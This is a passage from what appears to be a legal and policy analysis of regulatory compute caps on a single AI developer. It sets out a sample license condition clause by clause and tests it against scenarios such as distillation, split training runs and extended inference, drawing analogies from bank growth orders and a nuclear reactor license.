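The agency can reduce that delay, and weaken a fair-notice defense, by answering questions early.

| Method | What it settles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance ruling | Whether one planned run or arrangement is lawful | Slow answers hold up the licensee |
| Published examples | How the rules apply to common cases | New methods may not resemble them |
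| Technical referee | A disputed count or test result | The agency must keep the final decision |
| Scheduled updates | When and how the number can change | Progress may be faster than the schedule |

Advance rulings are probably the most useful option for a cap on one company, because the agency has only one licensee to answer. Tax authorities already give taxpayers private rulings on planned transactions. The licensee could describe its two-model arrangement and get an answer within, say, ten working days. A ruling should protect the licensee only if its description was accurate and complete. If the agency missed the deadline, the licensee could go ahead without risking a penalty, but the agency could still order it to stop.

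Advance rulings have a drawback for the agency too, because a licensee could submit twenty variations of a plan to find out exactly where the line is. That is acceptable if the line is in the right place, and the agency would also learn from the questions where its wording was weak.

Published examples help developers predict how the agency would treat them, and they make unequal treatment easier to detect. A good example would show the arithmetic. For instance, a model that used 4.4×10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 0.7×10^26 for reinforcement learning used 5.1×10^26 in total, which exceeds a cap of 5×10^26 by 0.1×10^26. The agency should state that the examples are official and bind it until it withdraws them. It can also publish its advance rulings as further examples, with trade secrets removed.

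A technical referee could settle factual disputes, such as whether a run used 4.8×10^26 or 5.2×10^26 operations. The licensee and the agency would choose an independent engineer from an agreed list, who would review the logs and issue a finding within two weeks. The law limits how much public power an agency can give a private person. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a subsidy program because the FCC kept the final authority. The agency should therefore be able to reject the referee's findings of fact if it gives written reasons. The agency and the courts should still decide what "training run" means.

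**Scheduled updates** address the problem of a cap becoming outdated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it. The FCC's experience supports this, since it kept a 30% limit from 1993 to 2009 while television changed. Even if the license sets the dates and formula in advance, the licensing agency should check the formula against new evidence at each update, because an automatic reduction can become as arbitrary as an old number.

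These methods mainly help with notice, and the records they produce would also help the agency explain its decisions. None of them can give the agency authority that the statute doesn't, or make a cap lawful if it was imposed to punish criticism.

### What happens while the court decides

A judge could suspend the cap before ruling on whether it is lawful. In 90 days without a cap, the licensee could add about 3.1×10^26 FLOP to a model already trained with 4.8×10^26. The larger model would then already exist even if the agency later won. The statute could reduce this risk by sending challenges directly to an appeals court on a short timetable. The agency could also ask the judge to make any suspension conditional on sealing the weights of models above the cap until the case ended.

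A win for the licensee doesn't always end the restriction at once. Courts weigh how serious the agency's mistake was and how disruptive it would be to strike down the rule, as the D.C. Circuit explained in Comcast's case before striking down the rule there. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down an FCC limit on owning several leading television stations in one market, but delayed the effect for 90 days. If the only problem with a cap was the AI regulator's explanation, a similar delay could give the regulator time to write better reasons for the same cap.

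### Legal certainty and proportionality in the European Union

EU law's close equivalent to fair notice is the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules that impose burdens to be clear and predictable. Companies can also rely on legitimate expectations created by specific official assurances. Suppose a regulator accepted compute estimates with a 30% margin of error, as the European Commission now does for reporting, and then penalized a developer that reported 4.9×10^26 when the actual total was 5.2×10^26. The developer would have a good argument on both grounds.

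Proportionality is usually a stricter test for the regulator than American review of an agency's reasons. A measure must be suitable for its aim and no more restrictive than necessary, and its burden must not be excessive compared with its benefit. The licensee could argue that embedded evaluators and a limit on deployment would reduce the danger enough without a training cap. An American agency must usually consider serious alternatives, but it doesn't generally have to choose the least restrictive one that works. EU courts give lawmakers wide discretion over technical policy and tend to examine a penalty on one company more closely than a rule for everyone.

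A developer could also argue in Europe that the regulator lacks the authority to impose a cap. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer for refusing. The Act doesn't expressly let the Commission limit the size of the developer's future models. The Commission could try to justify a training cap under its power to request measures against serious systemic risk, but the developer would answer that such a large restriction needs a clearer legal basis.

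## A sample license condition, tested clause by clause

The hypothetical condition below applies to the imaginary licensee, which has hidden a serious safety incident. The agency wants to hold the licensee's models near their present level until the licensee has repaired its safeguards and reporting. The condition assumes a statute that lets the agency limit compute, capability and internal use after a violation.

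### The condition

> **Compute per model.** The licensee shall not train any model with more than 5×10^26 FLOP. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning, generating private synthetic data, all operations used to generate, score and learn from reinforcement learning attempts, and the compute used to produce any weights the model inherits. Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format. When the licensee combines models, it counts shared compute once and adds the rest. The total carries over to later versions and never resets.

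Failed runs and experiments fall under the quarterly budget instead.

> **Outputs of other models.** The licensee shall not train on the outputs of another company's model, collected or bought, without the agency's approval. Ordinary web pages are exempt, as are up to one billion tokens a year of code that staff wrote with an AI assistant. If the licensee trains a model (the student) on the outputs of its own model (the teacher), the teacher's compute total is added to the student's. If the student uses less than a tenth of the teacher's compute, its total is the teacher's total alone. This exception applies only once in any chain of teachers and students.

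Distillation needs its own clause because it uses too little compute for the other limits to restrain it.

> **Quarterly budget.** The licensee, its affiliates and anyone acting with them shall not use more than 1.25×10^26 FLOP a quarter for AI development, on chips that they own, rent or direct. Development means everything except approved safety work and serving customers. Unused compute does not carry forward. Chip-hours that cannot be accounted for from the logs count as development at peak speed.

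The budget counts operations continuously, because a company can easily meet a limit that applies on only one day. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, capped TD Bank's growth in 2024 over its weak controls on money laundering. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) averages the bank's assets over two quarters, as the Wells Fargo order did, but it takes each quarter's figure from the balance sheet, which gives the total on the last day. In principle, the bank could shrink its assets for that day only.

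> **Capability checkpoints.** Under the agency's supervision, the licensee shall test each model halfway through pretraining, at the end of pretraining and after each week of reinforcement learning. Tests shall use the index attached to this license, with at least the best tools and the largest inference budget that staff use. Training shall pause for each test and may resume 48 hours after the agency confirms receipt of a passing result. A model passes if the upper end of its 90% range is no higher than 165. If only part of the range is above 165, the licensee may retest on new questions for up to 30 days, and all results count together. Otherwise the model fails. The licensee shall also test a finished model before staff use it with new tools or with more than ten times the inference of its last test.

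The attached index would work like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with its benchmarks and scoring fixed on the day the condition takes effect.

The pauses are modeled on a reactor license. In 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let a plant in Vermont raise its power by about 20%, although vibration might damage its steam dryer. The NRC's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (2006) required the operator to hold power steady for 24 hours at 105%, 110% and 115% of the old limit. At each level the operator had to send in its analysis, then wait 96 hours after the NRC confirmed receipt before raising power further. The operator didn't need approval at each step, so a slow regulator couldn't stall it indefinitely.

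> **Models over the ceiling.** If a model fails, the licensee shall stop training it, tell the agency within 24 hours, and encrypt its weights and outputs with a key the agency partly holds. Nobody may use the model, inside or outside the company, except for tests the agency approves. The licensee may resume training from the last saved copy that passed. If a finished model fails only because of new tools or extra inference, staff may keep using it without those additions.

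The Vermont operator had to reduce power if its readings crossed a set curve. A developer can't reduce a model's abilities in the same way, so it has to return to an earlier copy.

> **Records and access.** The licensee shall report each month how many chip-hours and operations it used, and for which models and purposes. Evaluators the agency chooses may see all job records, code and instructions to AI models, arrive unannounced, and interview staff privately.

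According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, California's SB 27 would also require developers to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and serving customers.

> **Tolerance.** The licensee shall log operations with an approved system accurate to within 2%, and shall stop training a model when the logged total reaches 4.9×10^26 FLOP. If a recount finds a total between 4.9×10^26 and 5×10^26 FLOP, the licensee has not violated this condition unless it meant to exceed the lower figure.

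Reactors have a similar margin. eCFR's *Technical specifications* requires automatic protective devices to act early enough to correct a problem before the reactor exceeds its safety limit.

> **Workarounds and advance rulings.** The licensee shall not arrange its work to defeat these limits, for example by splitting a project among contractors. If an arrangement has that effect without that purpose, the agency may order the licensee to stop, and may penalize only what the licensee does after the order. A better training method is not a workaround. If the licensee describes a plan fully and accurately, the agency shall rule on it within ten working days. If the agency is late, the licensee may go ahead with the plan without penalty until the agency rules.

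The sentence about better methods matters because almost any improvement in training has the effect of loosening a compute cap.

> **Automatic consequences.** The licensee shall treat a model that exceeds 5×10^26 FLOP as over the ceiling. Each FLOP used beyond the quarterly budget reduces the following budgets by a total of two FLOP. For each quarter that the licensee is late on its repair plan, the budget shrinks by 7% until the licensee catches up. The agency decides on fines separately and may impose at most one fine per act.

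The 7% comes from the TD Bank order. If the bank misses its deadline, the OCC may make it shrink by up to 7%, and by up to 7% more for each further year of noncompliance. The word "may" leaves the bank room to lobby. The wording for reactors is stricter. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without permission.

The sample condition makes a consequence automatic only if the agency can reverse it. A licensee four quarters late would lose about 25% of its budget and regain all of it once it caught up. The agency can also unseal a model if it later finds the count was wrong.

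> **Review.** Every six months, the agency shall compare the compute cap with current evidence on training efficiency. It may divide the cap by up to 1.7 if it gives written reasons. A run already under way keeps the earlier cap for another 150 days. The whole condition expires after two years unless the agency makes new findings.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that under SB 27 a state office would adjust the caps every quarter. Quarterly adjustments would follow the technology more closely, but a licensee on a tight budget may need most of a year for one run, and the caps would change several times before it finished.

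> **Release.** The limits end when the licensee has carried out its approved repair plan, passed every test in that plan before an outside reviewer whom the agency accepts, and gone two consecutive quarters without a violation. The agency shall answer a request for release within 30 days and give its reasons. The duties on records and access continue for another year.

Existing orders differ on how much a company must finish before its limit ends. TD Bank's growth limit lasts until the bank complies with every actionable article and the OCC ends the whole order, so one unfinished item could prolong it. The Federal Reserve tied the end of Wells Fargo's cap only to the first of two outside reviews, and its *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* (2025) left the bank's other duties in force. The sample condition follows the Fed's approach because a licensee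 has more reason to fix problems if it can get the cap lifted before everything else is finished.

Release under both bank orders depends on the regulator's judgment, while the Vermont license relied more on facts an inspector could observe. Its special condition expired once the steam dryer had been visually inspected at three scheduled refueling outages, provided the inspections found no new unacceptable flaws or growth of old ones from fatigue. If inspectors found such a flaw, the extra monitoring continued for another operating cycle. An AI repair plan could similarly require the licensee to report ten simulated incidents, each within 72 hours, and to start again if it missed a deadline.

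### How the limits work together

For a new model, the budget is tighter than the compute cap. The licensee could put at most 2.5×10^26 FLOP into one by the first review. If the agency then divided the cap by 1.7, the new cap would be about 2.9×10^26. Without the 150-day rule, no new model could ever reach 5×10^26, and the licensee could fairly complain that the main number in its license was meaningless. With the rule, a run that began on the first day could reach 4.9×10^26 in the fourth quarter, but only if the licensee used nearly its whole budget on that run.

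The compute cap matters sooner for existing models that are already close to it, however much of the budget is left.

The budget also makes the testing pauses less disruptive to development, because it lets the full fleet work on development for only about 36 days of a 92-day quarter. A five-day test plus the 48-hour wait takes a week, so the licensee could fit several into the other 56 days while its chips served customers.

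If the licensee spends 0.5×10^26 FLOP after its last passing test and the model then fails, the licensee loses that work and gets back none of the compute, which is 40% of a quarter's budget. Even without a fine, this gives the licensee a reason to test more often than the license requires.

### A more efficient training method

Suppose a new method makes training four times as efficient. The licensee uses it in a project of 2.4×10^26 FLOP spread over two quarters, which stays within both compute limits. If each doubling of effective compute adds about three points to the index, the model scores 168 instead of 162. With a range of 166 to 170, the model fails, and the licensee has to seal it.

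The agency could prove the failure from the test results without understanding the new method. If the model had scored 160 instead, with a range of 158 to 162, the licensee could lawfully keep the whole gain. The agency could respond only at the next review, where the two sides would probably disagree about how large the gain was.

### A student distilled from a rival's model

The licensee buys four billion tokens of worked solutions from a contractor that produced them with a rival's model. Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on them takes about 2.4×10^22 FLOP, or 0.005% of the cap, so the compute limits do little to prevent it. The clause on other models' outputs prohibits this training because it covers purchased outputs.

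An evaluator could trace the dataset from the invoice to the training job. Proving that a model generated the dataset would require the contractor's records or the rival's account logs, and this license binds neither company. Passages that closely match the rival model's answers would be weaker evidence.

The remaining dispute is whether the clause should depend on what the licensee knew. As written, it applies even if the contractor lied, which would be harsh on a licensee that asked the right questions and got a signed statement. The agency could require such a licensee to return to a copy of the model saved before it used the data, and fine it only if it had ignored warning signs. The capability test might still stop the model if the contractor's data improved it enough, no matter who wrote the text.

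### A run split between an affiliate and a rented cluster

The licensee has an unfinished model that has used 2.8×10^26 FLOP of training compute so far. In one quarter, it trains a copy on its own chips with another 0.9×10^26. An affiliate trains a second copy with 0.8×10^26, and a contractor trains a third with 0.8×10^26 on a rented cluster. The licensee then merges all three. No copy took more than 3.7×10^26 FLOP to train, but the merged model took 5.3×10^26, which exceeds the cap. The quarter's total of 2.5×10^26 is also twice the budget.

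The rented share alone would keep about 25,000 H100s busy for the whole quarter. Those roughly 55 million chip-hours would be hard to leave out of a cloud bill. Transfers of the weights between the three sites would connect the work to one project.

The licensee's best argument would be that the contractor was independent and had chosen to train the model for its own reasons. A contract that paid for the work or promised the weights to the licensee would rebut that. The licensee might also claim that discarding one copy before the merger brought the model under 5×10^26, but the discarded work would still count toward the budget.

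The automatic deduction might cause a second dispute. The licensee exceeded its budget by 1.25×10^26 FLOP, so 2.5×10^26 would be deducted from its later budgets, leaving it with no development compute for two quarters. A court might consider that excessive if the agency added a large fine.

### A score that straddles the ceiling

A model scores 163, with a range of 160 to 166. Under the text, this is not yet a failure, but training stays paused. If a second test of equal precision also gave 163, and its errors were independent of the first, the top of the combined range would be about 165.1, still slightly too high. A third such result would lower it to about 164.7, and the model would pass. Three five-day tests fit within the 30 days.

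Chemical regulation resolves this kind of doubt in the company's favor. EPA's *Consent Order and Determinations Supporting Consent Order* (2024), a template for orders on new chemicals, bars a company from making more than a set quantity until it submits toxicity tests. If the EPA finds the results scientifically equivocal, the company may exceed that quantity, though the order's other restrictions remain. Under an AI cap, the same rule would reward developers for poor testing. The Vermont license is a better model because it required the operator to return to its original power if it hadn't resolved the uncertainties in its steam dryer analysis within 90 days.

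The licensee could still argue that a bad result came from a faulty test, such as one in which a tool crashed. The template treats invalid data separately from equivocal data. It gives the EPA six weeks to reject a study, the company four weeks to refute the finding, and the EPA four more to reply. That adds up to 14 weeks, and in one actual order the EPA wanted some results at least that long before production reached the limit. An AI licensee couldn't train the model while it waited, so a technical referee should settle the question in days.

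### An old model made stronger by longer inference

The licensee's researchers take a finished model that scores 160 and let it use 100 times as much inference on each problem. It now scores 167, with a range of 165.5 to 168.5. The compute cap doesn't apply because the model's weights haven't changed. But the increase in inference exceeds the tenfold limit, so the licensee had to test the new arrangement before using it. The model fails the test in that form, and staff may use it only with less inference.

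The job logs would contain the evidence, but if a program had divided each problem among ordinary requests, evaluators would have to read that program or ask the researchers how they worked. The licensee could reply that the requests were separate tasks, since the condition doesn't define "task". An advance ruling with examples would help, though researchers will keep inventing new ways to divide work.

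Customers are a larger gap, because they could build the same arrangement themselves and the condition restricts only the licensee's staff. The agency could limit how much inference each customer buys, but that would take away more of the business the cap is supposed to preserve.

The budget only loosely limits the researchers. If training left 0.05×10^26 FLOP in a quarter, they could still get about 25 million long answers from a model with 10^12 active parameters, each using 100 times the compute of a 1,000-token answer.

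### Compared with a single number

The simplest alternative is one sentence: "No model trained with more than 5×10^26 FLOP."

| | Single number | Layered condition |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient method | Allows it | Stops a model that fails the test |
| Student of a rival's model | Allows it | Prohibits it, if the agency can trace the data |
| Split run | Unclear whether the parts add up | Counts every part |
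| Score that straddles the ceiling | Requires no test | Keeps training paused until the result is clear |
| Longer inference | Allows it | Restricts staff but not customers |
| Numbers the agency has to justify | One | More than a dozen |
| Staff the agency needs | Auditors for one total | Auditors, testers, evaluators, and lawyers to answer questions |

The single number is much easier to write and check, but it doesn't define what counts as training compute. The layered condition does, but it gives the licensee more numbers to challenge, including the 165 ceiling and the 7% cut, and the agency would need reasons for each. The license should also state that if a court strikes down one limit, the others stay in force.

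An agency without enough testers could begin with a shorter condition with the compute cap and its counting rules, the quarterly budget, the tolerance, evaluator access, and the clauses on review and release. It would cover the split run and avoid most arguments about how to count compute. It would do little to limit capability gains from a better training method or longer inference, so the agency should add the capability test as soon as it can run one reliably.
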